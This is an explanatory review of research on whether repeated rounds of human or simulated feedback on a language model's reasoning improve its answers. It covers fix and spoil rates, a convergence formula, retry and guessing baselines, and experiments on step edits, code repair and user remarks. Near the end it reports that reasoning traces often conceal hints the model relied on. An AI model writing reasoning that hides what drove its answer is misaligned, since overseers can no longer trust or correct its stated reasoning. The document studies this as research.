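# Does repeated human feedback on a model's reasoning improve its answers?

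## Background: what a round of feedback on reasoning is

A language model that solves a problem usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. A person can read that working and point to a mistake in it, and the model can then try again. Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 8 pencils for the office and divides the rest equally among 8 classes. How many pencils does each class get? A model might reply:

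1. Four boxes of 12 make 48 pencils.
2. Dividing 48 pencils among 8 classes gives 6 each.
3. Each class gets 6 pencils.

A teacher comments that step 2 leaves out the office, which keeps its 8 pencils before the classes get any. On its next try, the model subtracts 8 from 48, divides the remaining 40 by 8 and correctly answers 5. The teacher located the mistake and supplied the overlooked fact but left the arithmetic to the model.

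Later corrections of this kind are much less clearly helpful than the first. The remaining mistakes are the ones that earlier comments failed to remove, and each new attempt could also break something that was right.

### Basic terms

The numbered steps above form a *reasoning trace*, the written intermediate steps that a model produces before its final answer. Many papers call this a "chain of thought". A trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) includes a trace in which Google's model PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically, leaves out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step, and then lists all four words in the right order. Of the paper's 300 traces on logical deduction puzzles, 45 ended in a right answer, but annotators found a mistake in 294, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers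 followed faulty reasoning. A comment can therefore correctly identify a mistake in a step even when the final answer is already right.

In a *feedback round*, the model receives a comment or correction on its answer and then answers again. The first answer is round 0, so the teacher and the model above went through one round.

*External feedback* comes from a person, another model or a checking program, such as tests run on code. *Self-feedback* is the answering model's criticism of its own answer. In *simulated feedback*, a model or program writes the comments in place of a person, often with access to the correct answer. A borderline case is a condition in *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which the answering model criticised its own mistakes while its prompt contained the correct answer. This condition belongs with simulated feedback because the decisive information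 came from outside the model.

Two rates describe what a round does to a batch of answers. The *fix rate* is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right, and the *spoil rate* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had the small model Llama-3.1-8B revise its answers to 1,319 grade-school maths problems without outside help. The model initially got 230 right and 1,089 wrong. When it revised them, it spoiled 44 of the right answers, a spoil rate of 19 percent, and fixed 381 of the wrong ones, a fix rate of 35 percent. Accuracy rose from 17 to 43 percent, but a user who saw only that change would not know that the model had spoiled some of its right answers.

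Accuracy can rise after a round even if the comment did not help, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. The *retry baseline* is the accuracy a model reaches with the same number of retries but no informative feedback. Many experiments also use *stopping at the correct answer*, which means that the rounds end as soon as the answer is right. A correct answer is then never revised, so the spoil rate is zero and accuracy cannot fall, however bad the comments are.

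### The loop as a formula

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down for a model that comments on its own work, and the same form fits any source of comments. With the rounds numbered as above, the answer in round *t* is

$$y_t = M(x,\; y_0, f_1,\; y_1, f_2,\; \dots,\; y_{t-1}, f_t)$$

where *x* is the question, *M* the model, *y*₀ the first answer together with its trace, and *f*ₜ the comment that opens round *t*. The comment has a source of its own:

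$$f_t = h(x,\; y_{t-1})$$

The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) defines human feedback as a function *h* that takes a question and one or more outputs and returns a score, a ranking or a text. In self-feedback, *h* is the model *M* itself with different instructions, so the feedback adds no new facts about the problem. With a simulated teacher, *h* also takes the correct answer as an input. With a person, *h* depends on what that person knows and notices, and two people may well give contradictory comments on the same reasoning trace.

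*M* does not change from one round to the next, but the text it reads grows. Madaan and colleagues kept the whole history in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating past mistakes, but this means the prompt also contains every rejected answer at each new attempt. Most models choose their words partly at random, so *y*ₜ can differ from *y*ₜ₋₁ even when *f*ₜ is empty, which is why the retry baseline matters.

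### What a person can supply

The least feedback a person can give is to say whether an answer is right or wrong. How informative this is depends on the question. "Wrong" rules out only one number if the answer could be any number, but three verdicts of "wrong" reveal the answer if there are four options. For this reason, Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *InterFeedback*, ended their experiment after three levels of hints.

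A comment on a step gives more information, as the teacher's remark about the office did. Comments range from vague ("check your division") to nearly complete. A very detailed comment can reveal the answer, so Jiang and colleagues used a filter to mask the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback.

The person can instead supply the corrected step, here "48 minus 8 is 40, and 40 divided by 8 is 5". They can send it as a new message or make an *in-place edit*, which means changing the step directly in the model's text and having the model continue from there. An in-place edit removes the mistake from the history in the formula, whereas a new message leaves it there and adds the correction.

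A person can give a verdict if they know the answer or have some way to test it. To comment on a step, they have to understand it, and to correct a step, they have to be able to do it themselves.

The same comment can also guide the revision of one answer or become training data. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in natural language, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two uses by how long the effect lasts. Their example of a comment for revision is "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4". It redirects one attempt but doesn't change the model, so the next user may see the same mistake. Training on feedback changes the model's weights, which affects its later answers to all users.

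### Why it matters for oversight

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Comments on reasoning may help because judging a step is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not have written a proof may still notice that its fourth line divides by zero. If the model can use that comment to correct the proof, the person has improved an answer that they could not have produced.

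Some evidence supports this division of labour, in which people find the mistake and the model corrects it. Tyen and colleagues asked annotators with no special expertise to mark the first mistake in traces on four kinds of puzzle. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, scoring between 0.979 and 0.998 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested at the time, located the mistake correctly in only 53 percent of cases. When the experimenters cut a trace at the marked mistake and had PaLM 2 continue differently from there, it corrected 18 to 44 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the task. When they cut at a random place instead, it corrected 5 to 22 percent.

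But these puzzles involved sorting words and keeping track of swapped objects, which any patient adult can do without help. They show that people can find errors, but not whether people can find errors in work that is beyond them. Checking becomes hard at the frontier of mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematical experts, most of them with advanced graduate training, spent more than 500 hours judging leading models' solutions step by step, even though they had official solutions to compare against. The solutions tended to begin correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a reader who checked only the opening would often have missed the errors. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues more generally that calculators, search engines and AI assistants let people check more, but that there is still a limit, since somebody has to operate the tools and interpret the output.

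Even where people can judge the steps, their time is scarce. Labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the cost kept the researchers from testing their own design choices at full scale. By November 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification had become the bottleneck in mathematics, because models produce papers much faster than people can referee them. An expert who spends an hour on a fifth round of feedback on one answer could have spent it on a first round on another, so whether the fifth round is worthwhile depends partly on where that hour would help most.

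### Origins

Researchers first took an interest in plain-language comments as a way to train models. People usually picked the better of two outputs, which conveys little about what was wrong with the worse one. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) instead wrote comments on 100 machine-made summaries, had a model rewrite the summaries accordingly, and trained on the rewrites. Only the largest models they tried could follow comments to any useful degree. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 5,000 summaries, spending $40,000 on data and human evaluation.

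Self-Refine, also from 2023, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it up to four times, with no human feedback. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, most of which concerned style or code. On maths problems the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points.

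Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that earlier successes in self-correction owed much to outside knowledge. Several earlier experiments had stopped asking for revisions once the model reached the correct answer. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent on a sample of 200 grade-school maths problems. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly concluded that self-correction worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training, but that no study had shown it working in general tasks through prompting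 alone.

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes these models as frequently checking their own solutions while they work. A second look without outside help now improves answers more often than it did. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues pooled results from five models and found gains on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic formulas whose solutions are easy to check, and the strongest model gained only a little. But in Zhang's tests of 29 openly available models, a second pass lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 settings on grade-school maths. An outside reader can still help because, as the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports, even advanced reasoning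 models often struggle to assess their own solutions.

### The kinds of evidence

In hardly any studies do real people comment on a model's reasoning over several rounds. We can use a simple mathematical model to calculate the effect of many rounds from the fix rate (how often a round corrects a wrong answer) and the spoil rate (how often it makes a right answer wrong), but we first have to measure those rates.

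Experiments in which people give the feedback are the most relevant to this question, but they are small. Zhao and colleagues used a single trained user, who understood all 120 tasks in advance and gave increasingly detailed hints over several rounds, the last of which contained the answer. The user steered the model towards the solution more than they criticised its steps.

Simulated feedback makes it practical to run many rounds. Jiang and colleagues had a teacher model with access to the correct answer comment on each failed attempt, for up to ten rounds, on nine tasks. This teacher knows more than most users would, so if the gains end early with it, they would probably end early with ordinary users too. But success with this teacher is only weak evidence that feedback from a person who is unsure of the answer would help.

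Records of real use show what people write when a model gets something wrong, and how many rounds they try before giving up. These records seldom include a correct answer to score against, and people who continue for ten rounds probably have harder problems than people who stop after one. Training studies change the model itself, so they can test whether a weak response to later comments persists after training.

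## A simple model of gains and losses over repeated rounds

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 problems correctly. A reader who doesn't know which answers are right comments on all of them, and the model answers again. If this round corrects 40 percent of the wrong answers and makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong, the model gains 240 right answers and loses 20, for a total of 620.

For any accuracy *a*, fix rate *c* and spoil rate *d*, the accuracy after the next round is

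$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-d) + (1-a_t)\,c$$

The first term represents the right answers that stay right after the round, and the second represents the wrong answers that the round fixes. The equation always holds for a round that has already been measured, because it just adds these two groups. We can use it to predict later rounds only if we assume that *c* and *d* stay the same.

### Where accuracy settles

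Under that assumption, accuracy in the example goes from 40 percent to 62, 74 and 81 percent. The gains shrink from 22 points to 12 and then 7, because each round starts with fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. Accuracy stops moving when the fixes and the spoils cancel out, which happens at

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

Here that is 0.40/0.45, or 89 percent. The distance to this limit shrinks by the same factor in every round:

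$$a_t = a^* - (1-c-d)^t\,(a^* - a_0)$$

In the example the factor is 0.55, and ten rounds bring accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point of the limit. The limit depends on the ratio of the two rates, and how fast accuracy approaches it depends on their sum. If both rates were a tenth as large, the limit would still be 89 percent, but accuracy would reach only 58 percent after ten rounds.

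The starting accuracy does not affect the limit, so a model that starts above the limit moves down towards it. At the same two rates, if a model starts with 950 right answers out of 1,000, one round fixes 20 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils about 48 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 95 to about 92 percent.

### When a round helps

A round raises accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means

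$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the example, *c*/*d* is 8. The right-hand side is 0.67 at 40 percent accuracy and 19 at 95 percent, so feedback that helps at 40 percent does harm at 95 percent. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) derives this condition for models that revise their own answers, and recommends further rounds only while it holds. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at 95 percent accuracy, no fix rate can make up for a spoil rate above 1/19, or about 5 percent.

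Two of Zhang's measurements show how much the starting accuracy matters. In grade-school maths, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 19 percent of its right ones without a net loss, because it started with so few right answers. On yes-or-no questions about a text, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35 percent and spoiled only 5 percent, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it started with 2,921 right answers (89 percent) and only 349 wrong ones.

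A person can change this balance by commenting only on answers that look wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader criticises 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones, and that the model responds to criticism at the rates used above. Over the whole batch, the fix rate drops to 32 percent, but the spoil rate drops to 0.5 percent, so accuracy now rises from 95 percent to 96. This gain depends on the model keeping most of its right answers when they are criticised. If it abandons half of them, the spoil rate returns to 5 percent and accuracy falls to 92.

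### How well the model fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the same formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds. In each round they showed the model its last answer and asked the question again, with no people involved and no comments on the answer. They estimated the two rates from one round, used them to predict the rest, and compared the predicted and measured curves on plots. The curves matched closely across eight models and eight datasets, though the researchers did not test every model on every dataset.

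They also tested whether the starting accuracy affects the final accuracy. By planting the first answers, they made Llama-3-8B start at accuracies from 0 to 100 percent, and it moved towards the same final accuracy every time. Even when all the planted answers were right, asking the model again lowered its accuracy. The final accuracy also depended on the wording of the request. With "Are you sure?" as the prompt, it was below the model's initial accuracy on grade-school maths, so accuracy declined from round to round.

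The fit rests on two assumptions that may well not hold in conversations with people. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, so earlier failures could not influence it, whereas a conversation with a person normally keeps every old answer and comment in view. They also assumed that the average fix and spoil rates stay constant. They found little change over the rounds on Llama-3-8B, but left external feedback to future work. The good fit is therefore much stronger evidence about repeated questioning than about repeated comments on reasoning.

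Reitich tested the formula on a chain of two different steps. The model Mistral answered a problem and then answered again after reading another model's solution. A third model then checked the result and replaced it if it looked wrong. Reitich estimated the rates of each step on two sets of problems and used them to predict the final accuracy on a third set. With a single pair of rates per step, the formula overestimated accuracy by 12 points on simultaneous equations and by 11 points on the most deeply nested arithmetic. With separate rates for each type of problem, the errors fell to 2 and 6 points. An average rate can thus hide large differences between problems, which matter even more when the rounds repeat.

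### Why the fix rate can fall when the model has not changed

This example, again with invented numbers, starts with 2,000 wrong answers. Half contain slips that a round of feedback has an 80 percent chance of fixing, and half contain deeper errors that it has a 10 percent chance of fixing. These chances stay the same in every round, and for simplicity, feedback never makes a right answer wrong.

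| Round | Easy errors before the round | Hard errors before the round | Fixed in the round | Average fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 45% |
| 2 | 200 | 900 | 250 | 23% |
| 3 | 40 | 810 | 113 | 13% |

The average fix rate falls from 45 to 13 percent because the first round removes most of the easy errors, leaving mainly hard ones for later rounds. After ten rounds about 350 answers are still wrong, compared with about 5 if the fix rate had stayed at 45 percent.

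Studies of code suggest that real errors are mixed in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as they tried to repair their own programs over up to ten attempts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to be fixed if another of the model's first tries at the same task had passed. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), models quickly fixed syntax errors and crashes, while logic errors persisted. That study also found that reasoning models kept improving over the rounds, while the others levelled off early.

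*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of a stronger DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model gained little after its first round of self-correction. If this holds more widely, the break-even condition is harder for better models to meet, because they have more right answers to lose and their remaining errors are harder to fix.

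Feedback may never fix some errors. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a system whose checker catches some errors and always misses others. Each round removes a constant share of the errors the checker can catch, so the total falls quickly at first and then levels off at the number it misses, unless the corrections happen to carry over to those errors too. A human reader who never notices a certain kind of mistake would produce the same plateau, however readily the model followed feedback.

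Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off despite good feedback and described the models as resisting it. They based this on the errors that remained as well as the shape of the curve. But a problem that the model has a 10 percent chance of fixing in every round will often remain unsolved after several clear comments. To show that a model becomes less responsive, an experimenter would have to run the same problem many times and find that a comment in round five works less often than an equally good comment in round one.

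### What retries and guesses would achieve

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 30 percent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 66 percent after three attempts and 97 percent after ten, even with no feedback. A study that reports gains of this size after ten rounds of comments has therefore not shown that the comments helped.

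The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a whole test's average accuracy makes the baseline far too high. Suppose the 30 percent is the average for two equally large groups of problems, and the model has a 58 percent chance of solving each problem in the first group and a 2 percent chance in the second. In ten attempts, it then solves nearly all of the first group but only 18 percent of the second, or 59 percent overall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), where small models attempted 128 maths problems many times. The formula described each problem well, but the average rose much more slowly because the models almost never solved a few of the problems.

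Retries within one conversation are not independent either, since the model can see its earlier attempts. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, 38 percent of the programs that never recovered were the same wrong program repeated ten times, and the share rose to 49 percent when the model saw its full history. The safest baseline is therefore measured by running the same conversation without the comments. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, ran this baseline and found that on olympiad-level maths, retries alone produced more than half of the gain seen with the best teacher.

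The formula also holds only if someone recognises the right answer when it appears. If nobody can, a fairer comparison is a majority vote over the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's solutions to grade-school maths problems for two rounds. This took nine responses per problem and solved 83.0 percent of the problems correctly, while a majority vote among nine separate answers solved 88.2 percent.

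Multiple-choice questions need a second baseline. After a wrong answer to a question with four options, a guess among the remaining three has a one in three chance of being right. If that guess is wrong, the next has a one in two chance, and the one after that is certain to be right. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy and only guesses among the options not yet rejected would be expected to reach 73, 87 and 100 percent over three rounds. Its fix rate would rise from 33 to 50 to 100 percent, so a rising fix rate on such a test is not evidence that the model understands the comments better.

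Models don't always guess by elimination. Jiang and colleagues found that they often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. Elimination is therefore a standard that feedback ought to beat, but it poorly describes what models do without feedback. A model that scores below this standard makes less use of being told an answer is wrong than a person who knows nothing about the subject could.

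### How stopping at the correct answer hides harm

When the rounds stop at the correct answer, the spoil rate is zero and the formula becomes

$$a_t = 1-(1-c)^t\,(1-a_0)$$

If feedback stops once an answer is correct, accuracy approaches 100 percent over enough rounds for any constant fix rate above zero. But stopping hides the correct answers that more feedback would make wrong. In the earlier example of a model at 95 percent, one round of comments raises accuracy to 97 percent with stopping, but the same comments lower it to 92 percent without stopping. Even useless comments look helpful under this rule, because the experimenters keep every lucky success and never expose it to another round.

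Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 75.8 percent to 89.7 percent when revision stopped once the answer was correct. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 38.1 percent after one round. Guessing alone could explain most of the rise. The questions have five options, so two rounds of guessing by elimination would fix half of the wrong answers and bring accuracy to about 88 percent.

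Even without the stopping rule, accuracy figures alone can leave the harm unclear. In the same study, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 on grade-school maths. As Reitich points out, this could mean anything from no fixes and 8 spoiled answers to 9 fixes and 17 spoiled answers. The fix rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. With stopping, GPT-4 rose to 195, which must mean exactly four fixes, but we can't tell from that run how many right answers further rounds would have spoiled. To measure both rates, experimenters have to put right answers through the round too and record what happens to each answer.

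The rule is realistic where a user has a reliable test, such as a fixed set of checks that a program must pass. The user can stop when the checks pass and loses nothing by trying again until then. Someone who asks for advice, an estimate or an informal proof usually has no such test. They have to judge when the answer is right, and if they continue too long, their feedback may lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

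## One correction by a person: does fixing a step fix the answer?

Most of the fix rates in the examples above were hypothetical. Several experiments have measured actual fix rates for a single round of human feedback, which range from zero to almost 90 percent depending on the task. If the first correction rarely helps on a task, later corrections are unlikely to do better, because the first round usually removes the easiest mistakes.

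### Editing the model's steps

In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, Cai, Chang and Han (2023) had people correct the written steps of GPT-3, a model now long out of date. Each problem got at most one round of corrections. The experiment is still useful because it shows which mistakes a small edit can repair.

Checking every solution is expensive, so the system first chose which problems people should look at. GPT-3 solved each problem five times, and the system scored the disagreement among the answers by their entropy:

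$$DE = -\sum_{a} p_a \log p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of the five attempts that ended in answer *a*. The score is zero when all five attempts agree and highest when all five differ. People received only the 40 percent of problems with the highest scores. Disagreement helped predict errors. On grade-school maths, GPT-3's first answer was right 93 percent of the time when all five answers agreed, but only 48 percent when they didn't. Users could apply the same test to their own questions, because computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

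People then edited the most likely of the five solutions by changing, adding or deleting a step, and GPT-3 answered again from the corrected text. In one problem, Clarence has 5 oranges, gets 3 more, and later buys 9 Skittles. GPT-3 correctly counted 8 oranges but then subtracted the Skittles and got −1, so the person deleted the subtraction. In another, GPT-3 wrote 303 for the number with 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones, and the person replaced it with the correct answer, 383. That edit hardly tests whether a model can use a correction, because the person had already worked out the answer.

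The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the twelve test sets. In the letter puzzles, the model joins the last letters of four words. In the coin puzzles, it works out whether a coin is still heads up after several flips.

| Task | First answer | Vote among five answers | People check 40% of problems | People check every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter puzzles | 49.2 | 54.4 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
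| Simple addition and subtraction | 82.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 97.7 |
| Grade-school maths | 56.5 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.3 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
| Coin puzzles | 81.4 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

The last column gives the upper limit for this kind of editing, because people checked every solution. Assuming the edits made no right answers wrong, they fixed 88 percent of the wrong answers in the letter puzzles, 17 percent in grade-school maths and none in the coin puzzles.

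On nine of the twelve test sets, most of the wrong solutions could not be repaired by changing, adding or deleting a step, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that correcting individual steps repairs most faulty solutions. In these cases GPT-3 had misread the question, chosen the wrong formula or put the whole solution together wrongly, so there was no single bad step to fix. A mistake can also be an omission. In *Improving Multi-Hop Reasoning in LLMs by Learning from Rich Human Feedback*, Joshi, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) had annotators classify the errors in two older models' explanations. Missing facts were the most common error and affected about half of the explanations.

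On four of the twelve test sets, a vote among five answers beat even the full set of human edits. Cai and colleagues found that voting helped when the model had sometimes misread the question, while people were better at repairing calculations. Using both gave the best results on most tasks, including 97.2 percent on simple addition and subtraction with people checking only 40 percent of the problems. This suggests that a user who spots an arithmetic mistake should correct it, but may do better to ask again from the start if the model has misread the question.

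Correcting one step was also quicker than correcting the whole solution. On grade-school maths it took 45 seconds on average instead of 77.

### How much comes from asking again

Cai and colleagues compared human edits with a vote, but they didn't test simply telling GPT-3 to improve its solution. Scheurer and colleagues made that comparison in their 2023 work, but on summaries of Reddit posts instead of reasoning. A version of GPT-3 rewrote each summary using either an annotator's comment on its most important shortcoming or only an instruction to improve it. Human evaluators then compared the rewrites with the original summary.

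The evaluators preferred the rewrite to the original 63.9 percent of the time when the model had the comment and 59.4 percent of the time when it didn't. A rewrite that was no better than the original would win about half the time, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from asking again. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 4.5-point difference between them could be largely chance.

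The comments had a much clearer effect on the specific problem they raised. Crowd workers judged that the rewrite fixed the main point of the comment 49.6 percent of the time when the model was given the comment, and 30.8 percent when it wasn't. A summary can improve in many ways unrelated to the comment, which probably explains why the overall preference changed so little. In a reasoning problem, a single mistake can determine whether the answer is right, so the effect on the specific point is more relevant here than the overall preference.

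Even so, the model failed to fix the main point about half the time when given the comment. People who wrote summaries from scratch, without seeing the comment, covered the same point 74 percent of the time, so the comments were evidently possible to satisfy.

### When the person knows more than the model, and when not

Two experiments compared people's comments with GPT-4's own, one on computer programs and one on lies in a board game. They had opposite results, and differences in what the commenters could know explain much of the contrast.

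For *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues (2023) recruited 16 programmers to comment on 40 programs by GPT-4 that had failed their tests. Two people commented on each program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs for each comment. It also attempted repairs based on its own comments. The table shows the share of repairs that passed all the tests.

| Source of the comment | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems | Overall |
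|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Programmers | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.7% | 52.6% |

On a quick reading, the researchers found obvious inaccuracies in 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments and 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers also expressed uncertainty at times, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the programmers' comments contained code or pseudocode, so they had not simply written the repairs themselves.

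On competition problems, human comments quadrupled the success rate, but about 85 percent of the repairs still failed. A better diagnosis doesn't help much if the model can't carry out the repair. The comparison has no retry baseline, so the overall gain of 19 points measures only the advantage of a programmer's comment over GPT-4's own. The programmers gave one round of comments, on finished code rather than a reasoning trace.

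In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues tested feedback on lie detection in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often betray their allies. GPT-3 read 102 conversations from a real game, marked the messages it judged to be lies and gave its reasons. Three expert players commented on these judgments, and so did GPT-4, which then revised them. None of the commenters was told which messages were lies.

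The researchers scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, rising with lies caught and falling with false accusations. GPT-4's comments led to a score 29 percent higher than the best expert's comments did, or about 0.30 against 0.23, as calculated from the paper's percentages. When GPT-4 judged the conversations without feedback, it scored about 0.22, so even the best expert's comments barely improved the score.

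Diplomacy experts may not be able to tell who is lying, even though they know the game well. The players who had received the messages during the game scored only 0.25 when they guessed which were lies. The experts also concentrated on messages that GPT-3 had wrongly marked, whereas GPT-4 more often pointed out lies that GPT-3 had missed. With failing programs, by contrast, the programmers knew something was wrong and could work out what from the code.

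The content of the comments mattered here. When GPT-4 received the words "No feedback." in place of a comment, its revisions scored hardly better than GPT-3's original judgments. When the researchers gave each conversation a comment written for another, the revisions got worse. So merely asking again helped much less than it had with the summaries.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried a second round, in which GPT-4 commented on its own revised judgments and revised them again. Average scores were slightly lower than after the first round, but they didn't change significantly. The second comments tended to contain less information than the first. No person took part in this round, so it tested repeated self-feedback, and an expert might still have found something new on a second look.

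### Comments from ordinary users

Few users write the careful comments that paid experts do. They are more likely to type only "other way around". In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether such short remarks still help newer models, using both planted errors and real complaints.

To create the planted errors, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash insert mistakes into answers that OpenAI's o3 gave to 500 hard questions, mostly on software, maths and logic. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive users was changed to delete all users. Gemini also wrote a short remark, in the style of a hurried user, saying how to fix the mistake. For the real complaints, the researchers collected 1,000 remarks from recorded conversations and filtered out matters of taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a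 pasta recipe.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers, given either the remark or only an instruction to improve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had resolved the issue.

| Revising model | Planted errors, no remark | Planted errors, with remark | Real complaints, no remark | Real complaints, with remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
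| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 26% | 53% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, 42.7 and 77.9 percent, but the gain exceeds 30 points either way.

The stronger model resolved most issues without help, but the remarks still resolved about two thirds of the rest. They cut the share of unresolved issues from 14 to 4 percent for planted errors and from 30 to 11 percent for real complaints. Gemini's unaided score on the planted errors may be too high, because the same model had inserted them.

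The gain shrank as the remarks became vaguer. With planted errors, explaining the fix raised Gemini's success rate by 9 points, only identifying the problem raised it by 6, and just saying "wrong" raised it by 3. The corresponding gains for Qwen3-8B were 32, 17 and 10 points.

The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for planted errors. Human annotators' agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked whether the revision did what the user asked, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint would count as a success.

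When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions of an answer directly, it often preferred the one made without the user's remark. For real complaints and revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose that revision 55 percent of the time and the one made with the remark 33 percent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because the judge favours polish over substance. The planted errors are good evidence for this. When only the revision made with the remark had removed the error, the judge still failed to prefer it 45 percent of the time.

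But the judge's preference could also be partly justified, because a model that concentrates on one complaint may neglect or damage something else. The human annotators said they could not rule out that revisions had introduced new mistakes. Neither study could measure the spoil rate, because every answer with a planted error and every program in the repair experiment was wrong from the start.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

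The corrections discussed so far were to finished answers, except for the edits to GPT-3's solutions and the comments on its reasons for suspecting a lie. Correcting a reasoning trace also requires that the trace show what went wrong and that the model change its answer when the trace changes.

Traces often leave out what influenced the answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models used hints but their traces revealed this in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. If the hint was wrong, a reader would see a plausible argument for a wrong answer and might never find the real cause.

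Some steps also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated after each step how likely a model was to give each answer. The models typically settled on an answer abruptly, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace, and the remaining steps did not change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the traces by up to 55 percent with a negligible effect on performance. If a reader corrects a mistake in the last third of such a trace, the answer may have been settled before the mistake occurred.

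Correcting a step may be more likely to fix the answer on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises 2025 research in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which how much the trace influenced the answer varied substantially by task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured this variation by planting errors in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They inserted a wrong step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The planted error led to a wrong answer in 4 percent of cases on grade-school maths, 22 percent on a broad test of knowledge and 41 percent on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

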